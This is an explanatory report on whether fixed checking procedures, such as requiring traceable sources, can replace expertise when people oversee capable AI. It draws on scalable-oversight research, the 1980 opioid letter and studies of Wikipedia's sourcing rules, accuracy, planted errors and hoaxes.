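# Can verifiable procedure substitute for expertise when overseeing capable AI?

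## The problem of checking work you could not have done

People who use AI systems often have to accept or reject work that they could not have produced and cannot judge directly. Suppose a doctor offers an opioid painkiller to a man with chronic back pain, and the man asks a chatbot how likely he is to become addicted. The chatbot gives a two-thousand-word answer with a dozen references. One sentence states that addiction is rare in patients treated with narcotics and cites the *New England Journal of Medicine* for 1980. The man has no medical training, but he must decide whether to rely on that sentence. This makes him an overseer, which is a person or group that must accept or reject work done by others or by an AI.

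His position is common. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026, found that 34% use chatbots for at least one health purpose, including 25% who use them to work out what is causing symptoms and 22% to learn about treatments. Nearly all of these users call the information at least somewhat helpful, though a wrong answer can seem helpful for some time. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people worldwide bring health questions to ChatGPT each day. It is less clear how many of them check the answers. *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models* (Yun and Bickmore, 2025) found that, of 63 chatbot users among 297 online survey workers, 12 had cross-checked the information and 30 had followed the advice.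 Both rates were lower than for search engines, but the sample of chatbot users is very small.

More capable AI makes the problem more common, because people turn to a capable system for things they cannot do themselves. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on AI in university mathematics, argues that oversight in general takes little competence where an easy check exists and full competence everywhere else, including on unfamiliar problems and research-level arguments, where trusting AI is most tempting. Calling in an expert for everything would not solve the problem. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) observes that in scientific publishing, AI produces manuscripts at machine speed while evaluating them still takes expert time, and reviewers are left to check whatever authors did not. Better AI does not necessarily make checking easier either. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), on the governance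 of AI output where errors are costly, points out that greater accuracy makes the remaining errors rarer, and that human inspectors are disproportionately likely to miss rare errors.

Researchers call the problem of how weaker overseers can supervise more capable AI systems scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined the problem as making good use of a limited amount of human oversight in training AI. By 2022, the focus had shifted to systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires. The man with back pain faces both problems because he is short of time and knows less than the system does. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) note in *Confirmation bias* that people who believe a system knows more than they do are at greater risk of deferring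 to it when they should not.

The later definition comes from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), which also describes a way to study the problem by experiment. Ajeya Cotra proposed the method, called sandwiching, in 2021. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary participants and less capable than experts. The participants try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the result at the end. In one example, close to the back-pain case, non-clinicians would try to get a model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature. Most of the methods under study work on the model or on the argument it presents. In debate, for instance, two models argue for opposing answers before a human judge. *Comprehension Audits*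 reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such a protocol in production.

### Two demands and four questions

Under a simpler proposal, the overseer does consult the literature. Every claim in a piece of AI work must have a traceable source, with a reference precise enough for the overseer to find the passage that supposedly supports it, and anything unconfirmed, disputed or uncertain must be explicitly flagged. This is attractive because anyone can spot a sentence with neither a reference nor a flag, and such a sentence is defective whatever its subject. Flagging is harder to enforce than sourcing. The overseer can check a reference by opening the source, but he depends on the system to flag its own uncertainty, because he cannot tell from outside whether a confident, well-referenced sentence should have been flagged.

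Opening a source can settle whether it exists, whether it contains the claim, whether it is right, and whether the evidence was selected fairly. The reference in the chatbot's answer shows how different these questions are.

The source exists, and confirming this takes a minute and no medical knowledge. A search for the title, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics", brings up a letter to the editor by Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. If the chatbot had fabricated the reference, the same search would probably have exposed it.

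The letter is only five sentences long, but checking whether it contains the claim takes careful reading. Porter and Jick examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received at least one narcotic, and found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it. They were studying the use of these drugs in hospital. The chatbot's sentence omits that setting, and the man with back pain would be taking his pills at home, perhaps for years. The source exists but does not contain the claim attached to it, so the reference fails verification as support for what he wants to know. He can notice this without knowing any pharmacology if he has the patience to compare two sentences and check what was left out.

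Many qualified people either did not notice or did not look. *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* (Becker and Fiellin, 2017) reports 608 citations of the letter, most of them as evidence that addiction is rare in patients on opioids. According to CBS News, most of the citations left out that the patients were in hospital. The CBS report itself wrongly says that nearly 40,000 patients received the drugs; that is the number of patients whose records Porter and Jick examined.

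A layman cannot tell from reading the letter whether it is right, even about hospital patients. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 study of the citations, told CBS News that hospital databases in 1980 were very limited, so nobody can be confident that there were no further cases, or that none came to light after patients went home. Nothing in the letter's five sentences would suggest this to a layman, who would have to know how hospitals of the time recorded addiction, or at least know to ask.

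Fair selection is harder still to check, because the reader has to notice what was left out. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, traced 15 scientific articles, including the 1980 letter, through 3,666 documents disclosed through lawsuits. The articles were real, but the documents used them to support five inaccurate claims about opioids. One claim, that apparent addiction may be "pseudoaddiction" that calls for a higher dose, drew on a report about a single patient. Some applications to the US drug regulator listed articles at the end without tying them to any statement, which would fail the demand for a traceable source. But even if every statement had been tied to its source, a reader who followed every reference would have seen only the evidence that the writers had picked.

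Today he would have missed, among other things, *Prevalence of problematic pharmaceutical opioid use in patients with chronic non-cancer pain* (2024), a review of 148 studies with more than 4.3 million participants. It estimates that 9.3% of chronic pain patients on opioids have dependence or opioid use disorder, with a plausible range from 5.7% to 14.8%. A determined layman could find this review with a search engine, so he can partly check how the evidence was selected. Weighing it is harder, because the underlying studies disagree so much that the review advises caution, and he would need to know whether their patients and definitions resemble his own case.

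In 2017 the journal added an editor's note to the letter, warning readers that others had "heavily and uncritically cited" it as evidence that addiction is rare. Anyone who reads the letter today can benefit from the warning without knowing any medicine. But the note came 37 years after the letter, and it took people who knew the subject to see that it was needed.

### False passes and false alarms

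A check can fail by passing a wrong claim (a false pass) or by rejecting or flagging a correct one (a false alarm). Reporting only one of these error rates is close to useless, because an overseer can avoid every false pass by rejecting everything, or every false alarm by accepting everything. False alarms also do harm. If the man with back pain rejects every claim whose source he cannot open, he may well reject a true warning about his dose.

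Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, show a trade-off between accepting false claims and rejecting true ones. In their model, a person questions an AI, step by step, about an argument he could not have produced. He accepts the claim once enough checks have succeeded and rejects it at the first failure. They require the probability of accepting a false claim to be at most some small number δ, and the probability of accepting a true claim from an honest system to be at least 1 − γ. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule for conflicts by drawing requirements at random and comparing them with fixed records.

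With more checks, the organiser catches more bad schedules but also rejects more good ones. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a long schedule violates one in ten of its requirements. One random check has a 90% chance of missing a violation, and the chance that 29 such checks all miss is 0.9²⁹, or just under 5%. Now suppose the organiser never overlooks a real conflict but sees one that isn't there in 1% of checks. A flawless schedule then passes all 29 checks with probability 0.99²⁹, or about 75%, so keeping false passes under 5% means rejecting about a quarter of the flawless schedules.

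The calculation works because random sampling gives each check a known chance of exposing a fault, whatever the AI answers. Zhang and colleagues stress that each application needs its own guarantee of this kind. An overseer could get one for the references in a medical answer by reading a few chosen at random, but it would not cover a study the answer left out, because the sample is drawn only from the references listed.

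Whether it is worse to reject a valid solution or pass an invalid one depends on the work. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) study scientific problems for which AI produces many candidate solutions, few of them valid. They therefore limit the share of valid solutions that the check may reject and, within that limit, reject as many invalid ones as possible. For drug doses, one would rather limit how often the check passes a wrong dose.

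### Three possible answers

In this report, expertise means knowing a subject well enough to judge directly whether a claim about it is true. Procedure means fixed checks that a person or a machine can carry out without making that judgement.

Procedure may be able to replace expertise. If so, a person who knew nothing about the subject could follow the checks, accept few wrong claims, and reject few correct ones, without needing an expert at any stage. Bowman and colleagues describe a similar goal for their research. They want enough justified confidence in the oversight that experts become unnecessary, even where AI outperforms the best of them.

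Or procedure may only move expertise to an earlier, less visible stage. Someone who knows the subject would still have to write the rules, decide which sources count or state exactly what a proof has to prove. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research with software tools, concedes a similar point. If every tool misreads a claim in the same way, and the framework does not flag that kind of mistake for a second look, the claim will pass, and only a human who knows what the author meant can catch the error. Adding checkers does not remove a correlated error like this, because they tend to err in the same direction. Ordinary management is a milder case. The blogger yondonfu observes in *Supervising unreliable experts* that organisations have long used peer review and similar routines to supervise specialists who know more than their managers,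 but that managers who do this well learn a good deal about the subject along the way.

The remaining possibility is that procedure can identify the hard cases, though not settle them, and escalate them to someone with more expertise. If 20 of 1,000 claims are wrong, and a check flags 90% of the wrong claims and 5% of the correct ones, the expert receives 18 wrong claims and 49 correct ones. The expert then reviews 67 claims instead of 1,000, and the check misses two errors. If the AI improves until only two claims in 1,000 are wrong, the same check still sends the expert about 50 correct claims, along with at most two wrong ones.

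Nine cases can help distinguish these answers. They include Wikipedia's rule that every claim be traceable to a source, volunteers who classify images, AI systems that cite sources or flag doubt, experiments with judges who lack the relevant knowledge, and the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was open from 1859 until November 2026. If procedure replaces expertise, the rates of both errors should be low with no expert anywhere in the process, including its design. If expertise has merely moved, we should find the people who supply it, and the procedure should do worse where they are missing. If procedure sorts the work, the items that nobody flagged should contain far fewer errors than the flagged ones. This matters because in most such systems no expert will ever look at the unflagged items.

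## Wikipedia's rule that every claim be traceable to a source

Wikipedia is a free online encyclopedia that volunteers have written since 2001. Almost anyone can edit it without showing qualifications. When a stranger changes an article on kidney disease, the other editors must decide whether to keep the change, often without knowing anything about kidneys. They are overseers, like the man with back pain, but there are thousands of them and they have had 25 years to work out rules. Their main rule, which is close to the demand for a traceable source, is that a claim can stay in an article only if a reliable source has already published it.

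### How the policy works

Wikipedia's verifiability policy, as worded in April 2024, requires that a reliable published source exist for everything in an article. Editors must cite that source next to the text only for quotations, for anything that someone has challenged or is likely to challenge, and for contentious statements about people who are alive or recently died. A sentence such as "Paris is the capital of France" can therefore go uncited. This saves editors a lot of work, but they have to guess which claims someone would challenge. An editor who knows no pharmacology may not realise that someone would challenge a bland sentence about a painkiller.

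Whoever adds a claim, or restores one that another editor removed, has the burden of proof and must cite a source that states it explicitly, ideally with a page number. Citing two sources that only imply the claim when read together is not enough, because Wikipedia forbids that inference as original research. Once someone has supplied a source in good faith, the burden moves to anyone who wants to delete the claim. They must name a specific fault, such as that the source is unreliable or does not support the text. A sceptic never has to prove a claim false, which is often impossible. The arrangement works less well when people can add claims much faster than others can check them, as they can with AI-written text. Editors restricted the use of such text in 2026.

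A reliable source is one that is independent of its subject and has a reputation for checking facts. Peer-reviewed work usually ranks highest in history, medicine and science, but textbooks, books from respected publishers, mainstream magazines and reputable newspapers also qualify. Personal blogs and self-published books mostly do not, unless the author is an established expert whose work in the field has already been published by reliable publishers. Wikipedia itself does not qualify, so one article cannot cite another as its source. Reliability also depends on the claim, and a good newspaper is not a reliable source for a medical claim. A layman can look up most of this because he has to find out who published the claim, not judge whether it is true.

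Editors who disagree about a source argue on the article's discussion page or take the question to the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, where others comment on whether the source can support the particular statement. Since 2018 they have also kept a list of "perennial sources", which rates publications that come up repeatedly. The list seems to work. *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia* (2023) found that the median time a reference to a source survived was more than threefold shorter in the year after the source was listed as unreliable than in the year before. Where reliable sources contradict each other, editors are supposed to present each view in rough proportion to its prominence and leave the question open.

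An editor who finds a claim without a source can supply one, delete the claim, move it to the discussion page, or tag it "citation needed", which leaves the claim in the text but shows readers that it is unconfirmed. A different tag, "failed verification", marks a claim whose cited source does not contain it. Editors have no fixed deadline for resolving either tag, but they should delete unsourced and damaging statements about living people at once. In a 2006 email that the policy quotes, Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales complained that editors were tagging "I heard it somewhere" claims that they ought to remove.

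The chatbot's sentence about addiction would do fairly well under these rules because the *New England Journal of Medicine* is a highly reputable source. An editor who read the 1980 letter could still remove the sentence for leaving out the hospital setting. But if the article had described the letter accurately, the policy would have given a layman no reason to doubt it.

### "Verifiability, not truth"

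Earlier versions of the policy summed up the principle in the slogan "the threshold for inclusion is verifiability, not truth". The slogan was meant to stop editors from insisting on a claim because they knew it was right, though it can sound like indifference to truth. Under the current wording, an editor who is sure that something is true must still wait until a reliable source has published it.

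Jim Giles, who reported on Wikipedia for Nature in 2005, observed that a solar physicist could work on the article on the Sun but would have the same status there as a contributor with no academic background. If the two disagree, neither can win by rank, and most of the editors watching cannot tell who is right about the Sun. They can usually tell whether a textbook contains the disputed sentence, so it makes sense that people without credentials would adopt a rule requiring sources.

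Under this rule, articles inherit the mistakes of their sources. A physicist who knows that a textbook is wrong has to get the correction published elsewhere before adding it to Wikipedia. Editors can be slow to act even when a journal publicly retracts a paper, which anyone can notice without understanding the science. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) reports that the median time before editors correct a citation to a retracted paper is 3.68 years. Corrections took longer for papers that other academics had cited heavily, perhaps because editors hesitate to challenge a source that looks authoritative, as the opioid letter did.

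### How accurate the articles are

Giles reported the best-known test of Wikipedia's accuracy in *Nature* in 2005. The journal's news staff chose topics across the sciences and sent specialists 50 pairs of articles, each pairing the entries on one topic from the Wikipedia and *Encyclopædia Britannica* websites. Each specialist checked one pair for errors, omissions and misleading statements, without knowing which article came from which encyclopedia. From the 42 usable reviews, the staff counted 162 faults in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or about four per article against three. The specialists found only eight serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts, with four in each encyclopedia.

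Encyclopædia Britannica's *Fatally Flawed* (2006) called the study worthless and demanded a retraction. It argued that Wikipedia's having a third more errors was a large difference, though the journal's headline described Wikipedia as coming "close". Some of the texts came from Britannica's yearbooks or its student encyclopedia. One reviewer saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article on lipids and faulted it for omissions. The journal also accepted its reviewers' corrections without checking them. One reviewer marked "Crotone", the name of an Italian town, as a misspelling, although it was the preferred form.

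Nature (2006) refused to retract. It replied that Britannica disputed fewer than half of the reviewers' points, that it had shortened some Wikipedia articles too, and that reviewers who did not know which text was which would make mistakes about both. This is a good defence of the comparison between the two encyclopedias but a weaker defence of the error counts, since a fussy reviewer would raise both. *Nature's Wikipedia and Encyclopedia Britannica Analysis*, a blog post, reports a correlation of 0.57 between the two encyclopedias' error counts across topics, which could be because some reviewers were stricter or because some topics are harder to write about. The comparison also dates from when Wikipedia was less than five years old.

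More recent studies are much larger, but they measure whether articles have sources and agree with them, which is easier to automate than having specialists judge whether articles are right. According to *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, more than 60% of the sentences that need a citation now have one, after a decade of steady gains, but a large minority still don't.

A citation may not support the sentence it follows, either. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?*, Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2025) split 1,485 biographies into single claims and had a language model look for evidence for each one. For claims in an article's opening section, where editors often leave out citations, the model searched the rest of the article. For later claims, it searched the cited source if it was freely available online. About 20% of the opening claims and 27% of the later ones had no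 support. Walden, Ricci and colleagues (2026) give figures of about 22% and 30% in a later version of the paper.

An unsupported claim may still be true. It may rest on a printed book that the model could not open, or on a citation a few sentences away that covers the whole paragraph. But a reader who follows the link can neither confirm nor reject the claim. The problem is often worse in the opening section, which readers see first. In the 2025 version, 82% of that section's claims led to no accessible source, because the sentences that supported them later in the article had no citations of their own.

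Deciding whether a source supports a claim also takes more judgement than it seems to. Before Walden and colleagues used the model, they scored 160 claims by hand, with two team members scoring each claim. Their agreement was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the model's scores did not lower it, which is why they relied on the model for the rest. These were researchers reading about the lives of famous people, where the facts are mostly simple, so lay readers of medical papers are unlikely to agree more often.

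### Articles that contradict each other

Checking claims one at a time can miss contradictions between them, even when the checker makes no mistakes. Two articles can give different dates for the same event, each citing a reliable source that contains its date. Both claims pass the check, though at least one must be wrong.

To find such cases, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system called CLAIRE. It searches the rest of Wikipedia for passages related to a given statement and uses the results to choose its next search. It also looks up unfamiliar terms and tries to distinguish people or places with the same name. It then scores the statement from 0 to 1 for how likely it is that something elsewhere contradicts it, and a person makes the final decision. In one example, an article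 stated that the French nobleman François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the title of Châtellerault in 1515, but a table in another article dated the title's creation to 1492, the year he was born.

The team ran CLAIRE on 700 statements drawn at random from English Wikipedia. It flagged 44 as possible contradictions, and the team confirmed 23 by hand, or 3.3% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is probably between 1.6% and 5%, though it could be higher because CLAIRE misses some contradictions. Across the whole encyclopedia, even the low end comes to more than 37 million statements. Some contradictions are harmless. In a larger collection of 331 contradictions, about a tenth came from different definitions of the same term, so both statements could be right. More than half involved conflicting numbers, and many of those differed by only one, often in a date.

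Looking for contradictions between statements is a check on truth that requires hardly any expertise, since anyone can see that 1492 and 1515 differ. But a contradiction only shows that something is wrong. To find out which statement to change, someone has to go back to the sources, and if the sources also disagree, someone has to know which to believe. Nearly half of the system's 44 flags were false alarms, and it often confused things that share a name or treated ordinary rounding as a conflict. Given one contradicted statement and one sound one, it scored the contradicted one higher about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and current models would probably do better. It was already useful as an aid to people, as eight experienced editors found 65% more contradictions per hour with it than with search engines and chatbots.

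### Who does the checking

A citation protects readers only if somebody opens it. Piccardi, Redi and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia*, recorded how readers of English Wikipedia used references over four weeks in 2019. Readers clicked a reference in 0.29% of page views (0.56% on desktop computers and 0.13% on mobile devices). Of the 24 million different web addresses in the references, 93% received no clicks during that time.

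A low click rate could be enough on a popular page. An article with 30,000 views a month would have about 100 visits that included a click on a reference, and one careful reader who reported a bad reference would help all the others. But Piccardi and colleagues found that people clicked on references more often in short and poor articles, which suggests that they mostly wanted information the article lacked and that few were checking it. The study also left out anyone who edited Wikipedia during those weeks, so it does not show how often references are opened by editors, who do most of the checking.

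Editors have fallen behind with the tags. By January 2012, they had attached about 2.8 million tags to particular statements, three-quarters of them "citation needed". They had removed about 72% of these tags, after an average of 130 days. Of the removed tags, 43% were gone within a week, so the rest took more than seven months on average. The 130-day average excludes tags that were still in place. A tag's removal also doesn't prove that someone found a source, since an editor may have deleted the claim or only the tag.

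The backlog has grown since. Wikipedia's "Citation needed" page listed 520,608 articles with such tags in May 2024, and by June 2025 Wikipedia's article about the tag put the number at more than 604,000 pages. Volunteers are making faster progress on articles with no sources at all. The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's community newspaper, calculated in April 2026 that at 153 articles a day they would finish in about a year, which implies a backlog of roughly 57,000. One article they had recently fixed, on tile-based games, had gone without a source for nearly 25 years.

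More rules and automation might not help much. *Timely Quality Problem Resolution in Peer-Production Systems* followed 4,473 quality problems on Wikipedia from detection to repair. Problems were fixed sooner where more people worked on the article, whether or not they had edited it before. The number of automated programs made no difference by itself. Repairs took longer where editors cited policies to justify their changes, though this may only be because people quote the rules when they are already in a dispute.

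### Sanger's argument and the reply

Larry Sanger, who founded Wikipedia with Wales and later became a sharp critic of it, doubts that the rules explain its success. In *The Fate of Expertise after Wikipedia* (2009), he argues that a main reason the articles are as good as they are is that knowledgeable people edit them and others choose to defer to them, even though Wikipedia gives experts no special authority. In his view, Wikipedia's success therefore doesn't show that a reference work can manage without experts. He adds that articles suffer where aggressive editors drive knowledgeable people away, so there is no reason to expect steady improvement. He concludes that open projects should give experts some role in making decisions.

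Sanger also objects to using a survey of experts to show that Wikipedia can do without expert authority. Anyone who accepts such a survey, whether the 2005 comparison or a better one, is relying on experts to judge the articles. But this proves less than Sanger wants, because people may need experts to find out whether a procedure works but not each time they use it, just as someone can rely on a thermometer that a specialist calibrated.

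Defenders of the policy can reply that it uses a great deal of expertise, all of it in the published sources. An editor who summarises a good textbook relies on the knowledge of its author and reviewers, and only has to read carefully. Editors who seem to defer to an expert may be deferring to someone who knows where to find good sources. On this view, even an expert's word needs a source. Encyclopædia Britannica also insisted, in its attack on the 2005 study, that editors must confirm what experts tell them.

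The reply works best for simple facts. The worst article in the 2005 comparison was Wikipedia's on the chemist Dmitri Mendeleev, in which the historian Michael Gordin found 19 errors. One was calling Mendeleev the 14th child in his family instead of the 13th, which anyone with a good biography could correct. But the article also misdescribed how Mendeleev's work related to that of the earlier chemist John Dalton, and a layman might well find a respectable older book that contains the same mistake. The policy itself sometimes requires this kind of knowledge. To give each view its due weight, an editor has to know how widely specialists hold it, and to treat a claim as exceptional, he may have to know that it contradicts the prevailing view. He can learn this from recent review articles, but reading enough of them would give him some expertise of his own.

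The 2005 evidence does not settle whether the quality of Wikipedia's science articles depended on experts, because the reviewers graded finished articles and nobody recorded who had written them. In a survey of more than 1,000 scientists who had published in Nature, fewer than 10% helped to update Wikipedia, yet its science articles came fairly close to Britannica's. This suggests that the quality did not depend on experts. But a few specialists could have done much of the important work, and Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales said that adding a researcher to an article's enthusiasts could raise its quality enormously.

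An experiment could separate the two views. Researchers would give laymen and specialists the same library and the same time to write articles under Wikipedia's rules. Other specialists would then mark the articles without knowing who wrote them, counting false statements, omissions and views given too much or too little weight. If published sources supply all the expertise an article needs, the two groups should do about equally well. If Sanger is right, the specialists' articles should be better even where every citation in the laymen's articles checks out. Researchers could also test whether editors defer to knowledge by going through old disputes in which both sides had reliable sources, and checking whether the more knowledgeable editor usually prevailed and whether the article was more accurate when he did. Comparing articles before and after a specialist leaves would be less convincing,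 because specialists often leave over a quarrel, which may also damage the article.

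## False claims that survived on Wikipedia

A false claim can stay on Wikipedia until somebody objects to it or, if it cites a source, until somebody opens that source. Several people have added errors on purpose to find out how long that takes.

### Planted errors

In 2004 Alexander Halavais, who taught communications, added one false statement to each of 13 Wikipedia articles. One was that the abolitionist Frederick Douglass had lived in Syracuse, New York, for four years. Another credited a Disney film with an Oscar it never won. According to a CommerceNet blog post that quotes his plan, he intended to leave the errors for about two weeks and then repair any that remained. He expected most of them to survive, but editors removed all 13 within three hours.

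This was less impressive than it sounds, because Halavais had made all the changes from one account, as the philosopher P. D. Magnus (2009) explains in *On Trusting Wikipedia*. An editor who noticed bad changes from the account looked up its other edits, which Wikipedia lists publicly, and undid them all. Magnus calls this an association effect. Editors needed to notice only one of the 13 errors to find the rest. Suppose that each error, on its own, had a 36% chance of being noticed. The chance that all 13 escape notice is then 0.64¹³, or about 0.3%, so we should expect all 13 to be removed even if editors overlook most isolated errors.

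The 36% figure comes from Magnus's own experiment, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia* (2008), which he designed to test isolated errors. In late 2007 he added small "fibs" to 35 articles, nearly all of them biographies of dead philosophers. One said that Gilbert Ryle bought a farm when he retired and tinkered with machines for looking after livestock. Magnus spread the fibs out so that finding one was less likely to lead an editor to the others, and he removed any that remained after 48 hours. His raw data, *Fibs in the Wikipedia*, show that editors deleted 14 of the 35 and flagged three more, leaving 18 untouched. Despite his precautions, one editor who mostly patrolled for vandalism removed three in a row within 45 minutes. After adjusting for such linked removals and some other factors, Magnus counts 10 of 28 fibs as corrected or flagged, so Anderson's summary, *48 Hours on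 Wikipedia*, gives the result as a range from a third to a half.

Editors dealt with 17 of the fibs, 15 of them in the first nine hours. They seem to look hard at new changes and seldom return to old ones. One fib that outlasted the 48 hours, about David Hume wrestling with sportsmen in Bristol, was flagged only because a vandal later filled part of the article with obscenities. The editor who removed the obscenities noticed the fib two minutes afterwards.

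Magnus repeated the experiment 15 years later. Although both the encyclopedia and its community had changed, *Early response to false claims in Wikipedia, 15 years later* (Magnus, 2023) reports "surprisingly similar results". Magnus concedes that the method is crude.

Gregory Kohs, a former Wikipedia editor and critic of the site, left his errors in place for much longer. Durusau (2015), in *Most misinformation inserted into Wikipedia may persist*, quotes Kohs's own report that 63% of the false statements he added to 30 articles lasted for weeks or months. One was that the body causes the pain of inflammation by releasing rhyolite, a volcanic rock. A Washington Post story republished by the news site IOL gives slightly different numbers, with 31 articles and about half the errors still undiscovered after more than two months. The numbers may differ only because the errors were counted at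 different times.

These experiments agree rather well once the association effect is set aside, even though editors caught every error in one and missed most of them in another. In Magnus's adjusted count, 64% of the fibs lasted more than two days, and in Kohs's report, 63% lasted some weeks. The two figures should be close if most errors that get past the first inspection then stay for a long time. I would not put much weight on the match, though, because Kohs chose both the articles and the errors himself, and he used only 30 articles, so his true rate could be anywhere from about 45% to 80% from sampling error alone. The subject probably matters too. Editors corrected his error about an obscure canal in New York but not those about Ecuadorian customs or Japanese history, and the Post connects this with the fact that most editors are white men from Western countries.

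All three men deceived readers who had not agreed to take part, and used up volunteers' time. Magnus kept the harm small by choosing trivial claims about the dead and deleting them after two days. Kohs's case is harder to defend, because more than 125,000 people had viewed the pages carrying just three of his errors, one of them on a medical subject. He tried to undo the damage, but an administrator blocked his account after he had repaired eight articles. Another editor then began restoring claims that Kohs had admitted were false, on the theory that a blocked user's edits should always be reversed.

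### Twenty thousand hoaxes

Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied false claims without planting any. For *Disinformation on the Web*, they collected 21,218 hoax articles from the history of English Wikipedia. The whole subject of a hoax article is invented, such as a language or a war that never existed. They counted an article as a hoax if an editor had flagged it as one and other editors had agreed, after discussion, to delete it.

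Trusted editors patrol new articles, reviewing each one and either marking it as legitimate or flagging it. They patrol 80% of new articles within an hour. Of the hoaxes that were eventually found, editors flagged 90% within an hour of the patrol and 92% within a day. Detection then slowed sharply, taking a month to reach 96%, and about one hoax in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 50% chance of lasting another month and an 18% chance of lasting another year. This is the same pattern as with Magnus's fibs, in a sample several hundred times larger.

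The problem must be somewhat worse than the known cases show, because some hoaxes are still undiscovered. In February 2026 an editor nominated for deletion a biography of Jacob Isaacson, described as an American composer with his own system of musical notation, who appears never to have existed. The article had been on Wikipedia since June 2008.

Most of the hoaxes did little harm. Among those that lasted at least a week, the typical one had three views a day. But 24 of them had more than 10,000 views each before anyone flagged them, so pages that many people read can also stay wrong for a long time.

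Kumar and colleagues then compared 301 successful hoaxes, which had lasted at least a month and drawn at least five views a day, with ordinary articles created on the same days. The hoaxes had a median length of 134 words, against 71 for the ordinary articles. They also had more of the links, boxes and footnotes that readers expect from Wikipedia than failed hoaxes, which were almost all plain text. Editors seem to have relied on these features both when they accepted hoaxes and when they doubted genuine articles. They wrongly flagged at least 960 genuine articles as hoaxes before clearing them, and these articles looked even plainer than the successful hoaxes.

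To test how well ordinary readers could spot hoaxes, the team paired 64 successful hoaxes with 64 genuine articles of similar appearance, making 320 pairs. They showed each pair to ten people recruited online and asked which article was the hoax. The raters chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to suspect the shorter article, but in these pairs the hoax was usually the longer one. A program the team had trained to recognise hoaxes was right on 86% of the same pairs.

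The raters were not allowed to search the web or follow links, so this tested casual reading rather than the sourcing rule. The program beat them without any information about the articles' subjects. When the team restricted it to an article's appearance, it scored 47%, no better than chance. Its advantage came from facts about the article's surroundings, such as how long its creator had been registered, whether other articles had mentioned the subject before, and whether the articles it linked to were also linked to each other. Three-quarters of ordinary articles came from people who had been registered for more than a year, while a quarter of the successful hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old. Anyone could carry out these checks without judging whether a claim is true, and they worked better than reading the article.

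They would still produce many false alarms on their own. In a separate test, with equal numbers of hoaxes and genuine articles, the program was right 92% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate on both kinds and that one article in a thousand is a hoax. Out of 100,000 articles, it would correctly flag 92 hoaxes but also flag about 8,000 genuine articles, and someone would have to check them all. The team used the program to find suspected hoaxes. One was the biography of Steve Moertel, supposedly a popcorn entrepreneur born in Cairo, which had survived for almost seven years. An editor confirmed that it was a hoax and deleted it.

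A patient hoaxer can also adapt by planting mentions of the hoax in other articles before creating it. Among successful hoaxes that other articles had mentioned in advance, about a quarter were first mentioned less than an hour before the hoax appeared, compared with under 5% for ordinary articles. Anonymous users had often added these mentions, and the team suspects that many of those users were the hoaxers.

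### Three disguises

A false claim can enter Wikipedia with no reference, with a real reference that does not support it, or with a reference to something that does not exist or that nobody can get hold of. *An article is a construct* (2013), an opinion piece by an experienced editor in The Signpost, argues that editors often delete or tag a claim that has no reference, but are extremely unlikely to check a new reference, even one they could open online, unless they know the subject. The piece gives no figures, but its argument fits what we know about how rarely readers click on references.

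So the sourcing rule is best at catching false claims that cite no source. When Magnus attributed some made-up paintings to Michel Foucault, an editor removed the claim three minutes later and sent him a standard warning about adding content without a reliable source. But none of the fibs in Magnus's list has a reference, and about half were still in place after two days.

Flagging an unsourced falsehood does not always get it removed. In 2005, an anonymous Australian invented Jar'Edo Wens, supposedly an Aboriginal god of physical might. According to IOL, one person corrected the article's grammar in 2006, and another flagged it for lacking sources in 2009. The flag stayed there for about five years. In November 2014, another anonymous user looked for the god in several reliable works on Aboriginal religion, failed to find him and tagged the article as a possible hoax. An administrator deleted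 it the following March. By then the god had appeared in at least one nonfiction book. The literature search that exposed the hoax required no training in anthropology, but someone had to decide which books ought to mention the god.

For a hoaxer, citing a real source that does not support the claim is safer than inventing one. An editor can apply the "failed verification" tag only after obtaining and reading the source, which most people don't bother to do. AI-written text has made citations that don't support their claims more common.

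A quick search exposes most invented web pages and recent journal articles, but failing to find an old printed book online proves little. One user wrote 4,500 words on the "Bicholim conflict", a war between colonial Portugal and the Maratha Empire in India that never took place. Reviewers rated it a "good article", Wikipedia's mark for pages that meet a set of quality standards, and it kept that rating for about five years. The Signpost points out that such reviewers often don't know the subject and rarely check the sources. In the discussion below the piece, another editor argued that basic checks would have exposed the hoax at once, because nobody could find any of its main references online. He recommended treating every article with that problem as suspect. His rule is good for catching hoaxes, but it would also flag a lot of honest work on the history of places whose books nobody has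 scanned.

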